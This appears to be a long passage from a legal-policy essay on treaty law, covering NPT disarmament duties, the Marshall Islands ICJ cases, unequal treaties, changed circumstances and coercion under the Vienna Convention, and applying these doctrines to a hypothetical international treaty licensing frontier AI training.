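Article II already forbids Iran and every other non-nuclear party to make nuclear weapons. The word "never" in the proposed sentence would have gone further, because the NPT allows withdrawal and its duties bind a state only while it remains a party. The sentence would also have put one state in a special position within the lower tier of non-nuclear parties. A conference document probably could not create such a duty without Iran's agreement, which Iran had an obvious reason to withhold.

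The disarmament language in the Review Conference's drafts weakened well before the conference ended. Successive drafts lost the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states also forced out calls to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. These deletions matter in law because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. An agreed statement on possession would have been useful evidence for the non-nuclear states, but its absence leaves the NPT's meaning unchanged.

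New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their weapons, and he argues that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. On the narrow reading, the United States and Russia have a possible answer, since Washington has proposed talks among all five and Moscow has offered to respect the expired limits for another year. No court has been able to examine whether these offers are sincere enough to count as good faith.

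### Going to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, filed cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) against all nine nuclear-armed states. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains that only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six did not agree to be sued.

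The Court dismissed the three remaining cases on 5 October 2016 because it found that no legal dispute existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed them. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. In February 2014 the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were not meeting their legal obligations. But Britain did not attend, and the Marshall Islands did not specify in its statement what Britain had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. They split nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases.

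Judge James Crawford objected in his dissent that the ICJ had never before rejected a case outright for lack of a dispute at the time of filing, and that its awareness test was new. A future claimant could probably meet that test by sending Britain a letter setting out the alleged breach. But in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and are parties to the case. The judgment did not decide what Article VI requires or whether Britain had complied with it.

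### Suspending the treaty

If Marenia, the imaginary middle power, is a non-nuclear party to the NPT and gives up on the courts, its remaining legal remedy within the treaty is to suspend its own NPT duties by invoking Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The Convention does not apply directly to the NPT, which is older, and neither the United States nor France is a party to the Convention. However, the ICJ has treated the Convention's rules on breach as largely stating customary law.

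Article 60 requires a material breach, which includes violating a provision that is essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Marenia would therefore have to show that Article VI is essential, as Joyner's reading implies, and that at least one of the five has violated it. It would then have three possible routes:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. If Britain were the defaulting state, the other four nuclear-weapon states would all have to agree.
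- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. This is of little use to Marenia, which cannot build a bomb in relation to Britain alone.
- Any party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position with respect to its further obligations. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted this rule.

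The last route is the most promising, but it suits a different kind of violation. If a non-nuclear party secretly built a bomb, its neighbours would face a danger they had joined the treaty to avoid. If a nuclear state fails to disarm, they face arsenals that already existed when they signed. Marenia could reply that it had accepted those arsenals on the understanding that they would be eliminated, and it would have a better case against a state that was rapidly enlarging its own. Even so, it would struggle to show that the change was radical.

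Marenia would also have to explain why it had waited. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that knows of a breach can lose the right to invoke it by agreeing that the treaty remains in operation, or by behaving as though it does. Parties have praised the NPT at conference after conference while complaining about disarmament. Because they have complained and the alleged breach is continuing, they should not lose the right completely, but the five nuclear-weapon states would certainly raise the point. Marenia would have to notify the other parties of its claim and normally wait three months. If any of them objected, it would have to seek a peaceful settlement.

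Other non-nuclear states would have good reason to object, because they have kept their own promises and rely on Marenia's. A remedy against the five would reduce these states' security while leaving the five's arsenals intact. Unsurprisingly, BASIC, writing before the Marshall Islands judgment, thought dissatisfied states' only real leverage might be to block new non-proliferation measures or threaten to leave the treaty.

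### A promise that could bind AI developers

A licensed-developer treaty could be lawful without promising that the difference in rank is temporary, since Marenia is free to consent to a permanent one. But if its government accepts the lower rank because it expects that rank to end, the wording of the promise matters a great deal. Marenia could not enforce a preamble that looks forward to wider access. A copy of Article VI would create a duty to negotiate, but lawyers still dispute what that duty means after more than half a century.

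The treaty could instead give the licences an expiry date. For example, the named states' right to train above the threshold might lapse after ten years unless two thirds of the unlicensed parties voted to renew it. If it lapsed, the threshold would apply to every party and the treaty would become an equal cap. Unlike the NPT's 25-year term, this would end the privilege and keep the restriction. Ending the restriction would free Marenia to train frontier models, but it would also free every other party, including any whose restraint was Marenia's reason for joining.

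Licences would have to lapse automatically. If ending them required an amendment under a rule like the NPT's Article VIII, any licensed state could block it. The drafters would also need to say what a state must do when its licence ends, for instance stop training runs above the threshold and admit inspectors to confirm that it has. A duty to "work towards" equal access would revive the dispute over what "pursue" requires in the NPT's Article VI.

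Alternatively, any state that passed a published security test could get a licence, so the unequal treatment would last only as long as the difference that justified it. But if the licensed states controlled admission, as Forethought's founders would control good standing, they could keep the list closed in practice. An independent panel would make the promise of open admission more credible.

Marenia would also want every licensed state to accept a court's jurisdiction when it ratifies, including for disputes about licences. The treaty could require a written complaint and a fixed period for reply. This would avoid the argument that ended the Marshall Islands cases, over whether the respondents knew there was a dispute. The treaty could also specify the consequence of a breach, because Article 60 allows parties to write their own rules on this. Suspending the offending state's licence would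 suit Marenia better than suspending the whole treaty, because the other parties' promises would stay in force.

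## Does inequality make a treaty void?

Marenia might sign a licensed-developer treaty and later decide that the terms were unfair from the start. In the twentieth century several governments, led by China, argued that international law releases a state from such agreements, which they called unequal treaties, but their argument never became a general rule. Today a treaty is void if one state obtained it by unlawful force, but unequal terms alone do not make it void.

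### Foreign courts and fixed tariffs

Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanking on China in 1842, after the First Opium War. By 1870 Western powers had made similar treaties with China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand). *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?* (Craven, 2005) describes their common terms. The Asian state opened certain ports to foreign trade. Each Western power's consul, rather than local courts, tried that power's nationals, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. The treaties also fixed import duties at 5 per cent in China, 3 per cent in Siam and, for most goods, 5 per cent in Japan. Some states also ceded territory, including Hong Kong.

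The Ottoman Empire had long granted European traders similar court privileges, known as capitulations. The East Asian treaties were more openly one-sided, and the Western powers often acted together. Most of the treaties had no end date. Many contained most-favoured-nation clauses, which gave each power whatever any other power obtained and made the treaties hard to undo one at a time. When the United States gave up its limits on Chinese tariffs in 1928, Japan dismissed this as an "empty gesture".

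Western governments justified their consular courts by pointing to torture and corruption in local justice, and they came to treat the arrangement as temporary. In treaties of 1902 and 1903, Britain, the United States and Japan made reform of Chinese law the condition for giving up extraterritoriality. However, the foreign powers decided whether China had reformed enough. A commission they had agreed on at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 reported in 1926 that it could not recommend immediate abolition. Britain and the United States kept their courts until 1943. Marenia would risk a similar delay if the licensed states could decide when it was safe enough to have a licence.

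### China's dispute with Belgium

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius used the term "unequal treaty" in 1625, long before China's complaint, for any treaty that gave one side more than the other, even where the stronger side was being generous. Li (2016) points out in *Equal or Unequal* that Grotius still thought treaties imposed by the victors in a war were binding. After the First World War, China began to argue that inequality was a reason to set a treaty aside. Soviet lawyers similarly held that the duty to keep treaties did not cover "annexationist and enslaving agreements". In the late 1960s communist China put the NPT on its list of unequal treaties, although it later joined as one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

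The test case was an 1865 treaty that gave Belgians in China extraterritorial rights and a fixed tariff. Article 46 allowed Belgium, but not China, to seek changes every ten years. In April 1926 China announced that the treaty would end on 27 October, when the current ten-year period expired, and proposed a new one based on "equality and reciprocity". The two governments then tried to agree on an interim arrangement, but China wanted a new treaty within six months and Belgium wanted to be able to renew the interim terms without limit. On 6 November China declared the old treaty terminated.

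Woolsey (1927), in *China's Termination of Unequal Treaties*, sets out the Chinese government's arguments for ending its treaty with Belgium. China held that sixty years of political and commercial change had overtaken the treaty, and that fairness required that both sides have the right to revise it. It also cited Article 19 of the League of Nations Covenant, under which the League's Assembly could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable. Belgium proposed asking the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, to interpret Article 46 of the treaty. China refused because it considered equality between states a political matter that no nation could submit to judges.

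Belgium sued anyway, since both states had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In January 1927 Max Huber, the Court's president, ordered interim protection for Belgians in China, reasoning that money could not make up for the loss of some of their treaty rights (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1927). Under the order, for example, China was to arrest a Belgian suspect only through a consul. Huber lifted the order in February, explaining that Belgium had accepted a provisional arrangement (Permanent Court of International Justice, *Denunciation of the Treaty of November 2nd, 1865, between China and Belgium*, 1927). The two countries signed a new treaty in November 1928, and the Court removed the case from its list the following May (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1929).

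China had never taken part in the proceedings, and the Court never ruled on its claim. Li calls this the only chance an international tribunal has had to decide whether unequal terms can invalidate a treaty. China had some reason to distrust the Court. Woolsey noted that all but two of the judges who would hear the case came from countries with interests in China similar to Belgium's.

Most of the other treaties also ended through negotiation or war. Japan renegotiated its treaties in the 1890s after decades of legal reform. Britain gave up its courts in Siam in 1909, and the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne ended the Turkish capitulations. Austria and Hungary lost their privileges in China under the peace treaties that followed the First World War.

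### Terms, bargaining power and force

Critics of unequal treaties often treated three different complaints as one. A treaty can have unequal terms, giving one party most of the rights and the other most of the duties. The parties can have unequal bargaining power, because one of them would suffer far more if the talks failed. Or one state can coerce another into signing, by using or threatening force.

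These complaints do not always apply to the same treaty. Belgium's treaty with China was very unequal, but Belgium had not fought China. Its terms largely followed those of the treaties that Britain and France had forced on China in the Second Opium War of 1856–60. In 1858 the American envoy Townsend Harris negotiated with Japan on the basis that Britain was ready to use force if Japan conceded nothing, so the pressure came partly from a third country. The British lawyer George Keeton argued in 1929 that even a rule recognising only freely made treaties would leave most of China's nineteenth-century treaties valid, the exceptions being those with Britain, France and Japan.

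Nineteenth-century lawyers generally accepted coerced treaties as valid. The American jurist Henry Wheaton argued that a defeated nation had to be bound by the peace it signed, since otherwise wars could end only in the "utter subjugation and ruin" of the weaker side. This argument lost much of its force once states outlawed aggressive war. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is now void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

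The International Law Commission declined suggestions to include unequal treaties in its draft of the Convention. Newly independent states then asked for an exception to the rule that parties must keep their treaties, but other governments rejected it. Article 42 limits the grounds for invalidating a treaty to those in the Convention, so a state cannot add inequality as a further ground.

There were practical reasons for leaving unequal terms out. Li compares a typical treaty to exchanging an apple for a banana, and there is no agreed way to compare their value. An imbalance in one treaty may also make up for an opposite imbalance in another. A ban on one-sided terms would threaten treaties that help poor countries, as well as human rights treaties, in which states accept a common standard and exchange very little. At Lausanne, Turkey argued more narrowly that the capitulations were one-sided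 grants rather than real treaties, so it could withdraw them. Russia had made a similar argument in the 1880s when it ended the free-port status of Batum, now in Georgia. Britain replied that Russia had promised this status in a treaty and could not cancel it alone.

The British lawyer Ian Sinclair warned that if economic pressure were a ground for voiding treaties, any treaty between a developed and a developing country would be at risk. Unequal bargaining power would be an even broader ground. By contrast, judges could already use the UN Charter to decide whether force was unlawful, although disputes remain about how much pressure counts as "force".

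Scholars differ on how much of the doctrine survives. Peters (2012), in *Treaties, Unequal*, distinguishes inequality in a treaty's content from inequality in how states made it. Li builds on this distinction, citing her to support his view that coercion can invalidate a treaty but unequal content alone cannot. He would also let a state challenge terms that severely impair its existence as an independent sovereign, such as those that cede territory or restrict its territorial jurisdiction. This exception is hard to reconcile with the Convention's closed list of grounds for invalidity.

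Marenia might still try to use Li's exception against the two-member Council that Scher and colleagues propose, because American and Chinese inspectors could veto training runs inside its data centres, which would restrict what Marenia may permit in its own territory. But Marenia's courts would keep their authority over everyone in the country, and Li warns against reading the exception broadly.

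Craven thinks modern law has answered only the complaint about coercion, and only partly. Lawyers no longer treat lost sovereignty or a lack of reciprocity as reasons to question whether a treaty is binding. He argues that treating every treaty as a contract between equals can hide domination, including forms that outlasted colonial rule, though he does not want to revive the doctrine.

### Germany's army and Japan's fleet

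The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The victors accepted no such limits. They drafted the terms largely without Germany and threatened to resume the war if it refused to sign.

Versailles therefore met all three descriptions of an unequal treaty, but it was valid under the law of the time, which allowed a victor to dictate peace. An American State Department lawyer wrote in 1921 that the law treated a defeated nation's signature as voluntary, even though the nation was in effect forced to sign. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would not change the result, because the Convention does not apply to earlier treaties.

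Germany had a better argument in the introduction to the treaty's military clauses, which presented German disarmament as making a general limitation of armaments possible. By 1932 the other powers had not disarmed much. That December, Britain, France, Italy and the United States declared that "equality of rights" for Germany, in a system that provided security for all, should be one of the principles guiding the world disarmament conference. They intended to put this principle into a new convention. The declaration left the Versailles limits in force until the conference adopted one, but the conference failed. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was reintroducing conscription, and the League's Council condemned this as a breach. Two months after the condemnation, Britain agreed to a German fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, far above the Versailles limit.

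The conference that set up the commission on Chinese courts also produced the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The United States and Britain could eventually have 525,000 tons each, and Japan 315,000. Since no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, the United States and Britain could each have fifteen ships of the largest size, and Japan nine.

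Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total, or 367,500 tons. It got 60 per cent, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for their larger fleets to operate near Japan. Japan also gained from the limit on its rivals. If, without a treaty, the United States had built a million tons and Japan 400,000, Japan would have had a larger fleet than the treaty allowed but only 40 per cent of the American total, so the unequal ratio would have left it relatively stronger.

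Bargaining power was unequal too. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent, as their chief, Herbert Yardley, revealed in 1931. But nobody had forced Japan to sign, so even today's rule on coercion would not make the treaty void.

Japan came to see the ratio as a mark of inferiority and demanded the same upper limit for each of the leading navies. It did not need to claim that the treaty was void, because the treaty had a termination clause. Japan gave notice under that clause in December 1934, and the treaty ended for every party two years later.

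### When circumstances change

China's complaint that events had overtaken its treaty with Belgium has a modern equivalent. Lawyers call it fundamental change of circumstances, or *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"). Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can use such a change to end or leave a treaty only if it meets all these conditions:

- The change is fundamental and affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
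- The parties did not foresee it.
- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that the state still has to perform.

A state cannot use the rule to escape a boundary treaty, or if the change results from its own breach.

The rule offers little help to a state whose treaty was unequal from the start, because the inequality was one of the original circumstances. The Swiss lawyer Lucius Caflisch, whom Craven cites, would allow the argument only where a change had made an equal treaty unequal.

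Courts have also applied the conditions strictly. In a 1973 case, Iceland argued that changes in fishing had released it from a promise to let the ICJ decide disputes over its fishing zone. The Court disagreed because the promise was no more burdensome than before. In a 1997 case, Hungary argued that it could end a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge. The Court found that the parties could have expected environmental knowledge to advance and had provided for adjustments. It added that the stability of treaties required judges to accept the argument "only in exceptional cases".

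One exception came in 1998, when the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of a trade agreement with Yugoslavia, a country that had collapsed into war. Technical progress is a much less dramatic change. A dissatisfied state may not even get a ruling. The Convention gives the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction only over disputes about peremptory norms, so, as Li notes, no court has compulsory jurisdiction over a dispute under Article 62.

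An AI treaty could go out of date quickly. Suppose Marenia joins an equal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. After three years, a training run at the cap could match one that would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Marenia signed, more than the compute used for GPT-4. After five years, the figure would be about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The cap would then give Marenia much less protection from other countries' models. But Marenia's duty would be the same, and in practice lighter, because it could train far more capable models within the limit. Marenia would therefore not meet the last condition of Article 62.

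Marenia would have a better case against the duty to declare any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. If ordinary office computers eventually reached that power, a duty that once covered a few data centres would cover most workplaces in the country. That could well be a radical change in the extent of Marenia's obligations. But it would be hard to call the change unforeseen, since everyone negotiating the treaty would expect chips to improve. A power to adjust the limits would weaken Marenia's case further, as a similar power weakened Hungary's.

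A licensed-developer treaty might rest on the assumption that only very large training runs produce dangerous systems. If someone then discovered how to build such systems on ordinary computers, the parties might not have foreseen it, and the licences would no longer keep dangerous AI in a few hands. Marenia's promise not to carry out large runs would have lost much of its purpose, but it would be no harder to keep, and Article 62 does not release a state merely because its promise has become useless.

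Marenia would do better to have the main technical assumptions written into the treaty, with a panel to test them regularly and a rule on which duties end if one proves false. The clause would need careful wording, because Article 62 applies only to unforeseen changes, and Marenia probably could not fall back on it for a failure the treaty anticipates.

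## When does pressure invalidate a state's consent?

Under the Vienna Convention, coercion invalidates a state's consent to a treaty only if someone threatened the state's negotiator or another state used unlawful armed force to obtain the treaty. Economic pressure does not invalidate consent, though it is a more likely way to bring a country like Marenia into a licensed-developer treaty. Nineteen states tried and failed to add economic pressure as a ground for invalidity during the Convention's negotiation.

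### Threats against the negotiator

Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him". *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a commentary on the article, traces the rule back centuries. Until the end of the Second World War, almost all lawyers accepted that violence against an envoy voided a treaty but violence against his country did not. They reasoned that a state can consent only through people, so an official who signs in fear for his life is not expressing the state's will.

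The usual example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, whom Hitler summoned to a night meeting in March 1939. According to the French ambassador, German ministers chased Hácha and his foreign minister around a table, pushing the documents at them and putting pens in their hands. Hácha signed, and Bohemia and Moravia became a German protectorate. Hitler had also threatened to bomb Prague, which was a threat against the country and would now come under Article 52.

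Unlike Article 52, Article 51 makes no exception for lawful force, as Craven notes in *The Ends of Consent*. A country defending itself may use its army to press an aggressor into a treaty, but it may not personally threaten the aggressor's foreign minister with violence to get one.

### Force, illegality and cause

Article 52 makes a treaty void if its conclusion "has been procured by the threat or use of force" contrary to the principles of the UN Charter. A state that relies on it must show that force was threatened or used, that the threat or use was unlawful, and that it procured the treaty.

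Force here means armed force, as in the UN Charter's ban. A threat of force is enough to invalidate consent, and the usual test is whether carrying it out would be unlawful. Some shows of strength don't meet that test. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen 2025, *Yale Law Journal*) cites the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which accepted that a policy of deterrence need not amount to an unlawful threat.

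The Charter permits force in self-defence and force that the Security Council has authorised. A treaty imposed on a defeated aggressor by those means can therefore be valid, even if the aggressor had as little choice as a victim would have had. Hersch Lauterpacht, who prepared an early draft of the rule for the International Law Commission in 1953, argued that the "impersonal authority of the law" makes up for the missing consent. But Rasmussen points out that a victim that goes beyond necessary and proportionate self-defence may put the terms it wins at risk.

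### Why the whole treaty falls

In most national legal systems, a contract signed under duress stands until the victim cancels it. Two of Lauterpacht's successors at the Commission wanted a similar rule for treaties, under which only the coerced state could challenge them. The Commission instead made coerced treaties void from the start. A state that has just been bombed may be too frightened to cancel a treaty, which would let the aggressor keep its gains. Rasmussen adds that automatic voidness also protects other countries by removing one of the rewards for starting a war.

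For the same reason, no part of a coerced treaty is valid. When a defect affects only certain clauses, a state may drop those and keep the rest, but Article 44(5) forbids this after coercion. Urbanová (2025), in *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation*, accepts the awkward result that a coerced peace treaty would lose even the terms that favoured Ukraine. Saving the harmless-looking clauses would let the coercing state keep part of what it had extorted, and a court would have to guess what the victim would have agreed to freely.

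Article 43 preserves duties that exist independently of the treaty. An aggressor must still stop fighting and repair the damage, even if the peace agreement is invalid. An AI treaty would contain few duties of this kind. If Marenia had signed under an unlawful threat of bombing, its promise not to train frontier models would have no effect, and neither would the licensed states' promise to sell it chips. Countries that had joined freely would remain bound to one another, because Article 69 limits the effects of invalidity to relations with the coerced state.

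It is less clear who decides that a treaty is void. The Convention sends disputes over Article 52 to a conciliation commission that can only make recommendations. If voidness depended on a binding ruling, a coercing state could prevent one by refusing to go to court. Rasmussen argues that other governments may treat the treaty as void before any ruling, but that a duty to do so should in practice apply only after a competent body has ruled.

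### The nineteen-state amendment

The International Law Commission's draft did not define "force". When governments met in Vienna in 1968 to turn the draft into a convention, nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed defining the term to include economic and political pressure. The Soviet bloc was sympathetic to the proposal, but most industrialised democracies opposed it.

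In 1969 the conference compromised by leaving Article 52 as it was and adopting a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. In it, the governments reaffirmed sovereign equality, deplored that states had sometimes signed treaties under pressure "exerted in various forms", and condemned the practice. They attached the Declaration to the conference's Final Act, outside the Convention, and it is not binding.

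The case for the amendment starts from the Convention's preamble, which recognises the principle of free consent. If a treaty binds a state because the state agreed freely, it is hard to see why the type of pressure should matter. A country that will run out of fuel in a month may have no more choice than one with a foreign fleet off its coast. Craven observes that under the Convention's rule on duress, power becomes visible only when it takes the form of unlawful violence.

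States routinely bargain with trade, loans and market access, and in 1969 they had no agreed way to tell hard bargaining from economic coercion. Opponents worried about where the line would fall. Sinclair, for example, feared for every treaty between a rich and a poor country. Delegates also worried that governments would falsely claim coercion to get out of inconvenient treaties.

The severity of the remedy strengthens the opponents' case. Under a wider Article 52, a trade agreement that a poor country had signed under economic pressure would be void from the start, even if that country wanted to keep it. Its partners would then have good reason to promise it less. Letting the weaker state choose whether to cancel would have met part of this objection, but states would still have had to decide which kinds of pressure invalidate consent.

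Arbitrators have treated economic pressure cautiously. In 1982 the American oil company Aminoil argued that Kuwait had coerced it into an agreement. The tribunal held that pressure invalidates consent only if it leaves no other possible course, or if its object or means are illegal, and it found that Aminoil had kept its freedom of choice. The award is weak authority on treaties because the dispute was between a company and a state, but its wording leaves some room to argue that extreme economic pressure can invalidate a treaty.

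### The navy off Iceland

The International Court of Justice discussed Article 52 in the 1973 case in which Iceland also relied on changed circumstances. Iceland claimed a twelve-mile fishing zone in 1958, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to oppose it. The two governments settled the dispute in an exchange of notes in March 1961. Britain accepted the zone, subject to a three-year transition for its trawlers. Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the Court.

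Britain sued when Iceland announced a fifty-mile zone. Iceland refused to take part in the case, but it told the Court that the 1961 exchange had taken place under "extremely difficult circumstances", which the Court treated as a possible charge of duress. The Court held that there could be "little doubt" that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void. The rule therefore also bound states outside the Convention, as custom. But the Court would not act on so serious an accusation without evidence, and it upheld its jurisdiction by 14 votes to 1.

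The negotiating record did little to support Iceland's case. In its 1973 judgment, the International Court of Justice recounted that Iceland's negotiators had proposed in October 1960 that arbitrators settle disputes about later extensions. A week later, they said they would accept the Court instead. However, Britain supplied these records, and Iceland did not take part in the proceedings, so it did not challenge them.

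Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice added that Iceland had gained the most from the deal. Who gained most is a doubtful test of coercion, because a threatened state may still negotiate decent terms. The dissenter, Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, objected to the demand for documents showing what kind of force Britain had used. In his view, a great power can pressure a small nation in many ways, and sending warships inside the small nation's fishing limits may be enough to coerce it.

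In 2007 the Court rejected a similar claim by Nicaragua about a treaty with Colombia, because Nicaragua had treated the treaty as valid for more than fifty years. Urbanová criticises this reasoning, arguing that silence should not revive a treaty that was void from the start. The text of the Convention supports her, because under Article 45 a state that carries on with a treaty can lose the right to challenge it on some grounds, but coercion is not one of them.

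### How much must the force have mattered?

The word "procured" requires a causal link, and the Convention does not define it. Recent writing on Ukraine and Iran offers four ways to test it:

- Loss of choice. Lauterpacht would have required that unlawful force leave the state "unable to resist the pressure" to sign. A Dutch court took a similar approach in 1955 to a 1938 treaty between Germany and Czechoslovakia.
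- But-for cause. The treaty is void if the state would not have signed without the force. Urbanová describes a version of this as the broad approach, and Rasmussen quotes a leading commentary that adopts it.
- Direct cause. Rasmussen requires more than but-for cause, borrowing from the ICJ's rulings on compensation, which look for a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrong and the injury.
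- Decisive influence. Najandimanesh, in *Bombs for Bargains* (July 2026), asks whether force materially shaped the decision to accept the treaty, even if other factors contributed.

Rasmussen gives an example that separates but-for cause from direct cause. State X invades State Y, the war reaches a stalemate, and both armies go home. Much later, with nobody threatening to resume the fighting, the two states settle their border dispute by treaty, and X gets some of what it wanted. They would not have held talks without the invasion, so the treaty fails a but-for test, but it probably passes a direct-cause test because they negotiated freely.

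Rasmussen and Urbanová both conclude that a treaty ceding Ukrainian land to Russia under present conditions would be void. Rasmussen surveyed 55 peace agreements since 1945 and found none before the Russo-Ukrainian conflict in which a victim formally made concessions to an aggressor that had unlawfully forced it to agree. A lasting ceasefire before the talks would make a treaty more likely to be valid under Rasmussen's test. It would help less if Russian troops stayed on Ukrainian land, which Urbanová regards as a continuing use of force. In *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer*, Nacar (2026) warns against treating Article 52 as an absolute ban on post-war transfers of territory. He argues that it concerns how states made a treaty rather than what the treaty contains.

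Najandimanesh, of Allameh Tabatabaei University in Tehran, considers a possible agreement between Iran and the United States. When he wrote, the two governments had reportedly reached only a framework for sixty days of negotiations, after American and Israeli attacks, a ceasefire and an American naval blockade. The United States had threatened further strikes if Iran refused a deal, which he treats as evidence that force had become part of the bargaining. His argument depends on the force being unlawful, which the United States would dispute.

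Iran might also find it harder to prove causation for some terms than for others. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, under sanctions but before these attacks. If a new treaty largely repeated those limits, the United States could argue that Iran might have signed it anyway. Much harsher terms would be easier to trace to the bombing.

The loss-of-choice test seems too strict, because a state can nearly always refuse and keep fighting. A but-for test is too broad for peace treaties, since few would exist without the war. The direct-cause and decisive-influence tests usually give similar results, because both depend on whether a threat remained and whether the coercing state tied it to the treaty's terms. No international court has chosen between them.

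Rasmussen and Urbanová disagree about whether the Security Council can validate a coerced treaty afterwards. In June 1999 Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, under a text that made the suspension of NATO's air strikes conditional on the withdrawal. The Council had not authorised the strikes, but it endorsed the agreement the next day. Rasmussen thinks the Council can validate such a treaty, within the limits of peremptory norms. Urbanová replies that it cannot supply consent that a state never freely gave. If the Council has this power, Marenia would have reason to worry, because a permanent member that had threatened it could vote to endorse the resulting treaty.

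### Four offers to Marenia

Suppose the licensed states want Marenia to join their treaty and promise never to train a model above the threshold. They could put the choice to its government in four ways.

Suppose the other negotiating states offer Marenia 50,000 new chips at a discount if it signs the treaty. Marenia's consent is valid, because an attractive price is an ordinary reason to sign a treaty. If those states secretly paid the minister who negotiated it, however, Marenia could challenge its consent as obtained by corruption under Article 50 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

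Suppose Marenia's chip suppliers threaten to stop all sales unless it signs the treaty. Marenia would soon fall behind without the chips, but its consent is still valid because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only the unlawful threat or use of force. If the suppliers had no duty to sell, they are only attaching a condition to something they were free to withhold. If they had promised supplies in an earlier agreement, Marenia could claim for breach of that agreement, but the new treaty would stand.

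Suppose the licensed states threaten to freeze Marenia's foreign reserves and cut off most of its trade unless it signs. Whether this would invalidate Marenia's consent is contested. Marenia could cite the 1969 Declaration and argue, in the language of the Aminoil tribunal, that it had no other possible course or that the sanctions were illegal. The licensed states would answer that governments considered adding economic pressure to Article 52 and decided against it, and that the Convention's list of grounds for invalidating a treaty is closed. The licensed states would very probably win. However, if they sent warships to blockade Marenia's ports, they would be using armed force, and Article 52 could apply.

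The licensed states threaten to bomb Marenia's data centres unless it joins the treaty. If the threat is unlawful and Marenia signs because of it, the treaty is void for Marenia under any of the four tests, provided that it had no means of resisting. The dispute would be about whether the threat was lawful, since the licensed states might claim self-defence or Council authorisation.

The "Protective Actions" in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues are harder to classify. These strikes would punish a state for building superintelligence, not for refusing to join, so Marenia could avoid them without signing. But if treaty inspections were the only way for Marenia to prove it wasn't building superintelligence, the threat of strikes might still push it into signing.

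### What a reluctant signature proves

Marenia signs in all four cases, and in the last three it does so to avoid serious harm. Sinclair, whom Craven quotes, held that force against a state "does not, strictly speaking, vitiate consent". On his view, the law voids the treaty as a penalty for the unlawful force. This explains why a treaty signed under force binds a defeated aggressor but not a victim of aggression, although both may have been equally desperate. It also means that a state's consent can be valid even when it had little choice.

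Even when refusing to sign would be lawful but ruinous, Marenia's signature proves that its authorised officials accepted particular obligations, which is enough to bind Marenia and to let the other parties rely on its promise. The signature does not prove that the government thought the division of rights was fair or had a tolerable alternative.

The signature is also poor evidence of customary law. A government that stops training large models in order to keep its chip supply is not acting on a belief that the law requires it to stop. The licensed states could therefore collect valid signatures from most of the world and still struggle to show that a general rule binds the countries that refused to sign.

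## Why is the Security Council veto lawful?

The UN Charter, which almost every state has joined, gives the Security Council's five permanent members a veto. This permanent privilege is lawful because every UN member accepted it on joining. Governments also defend the veto by citing the five's special responsibility for peace and the need to keep great powers in the UN. Those arguments help explain why other states agreed, but they support a narrower veto than the Charter grants.

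### How the veto works

Article 23 of the Charter names the permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), Britain and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

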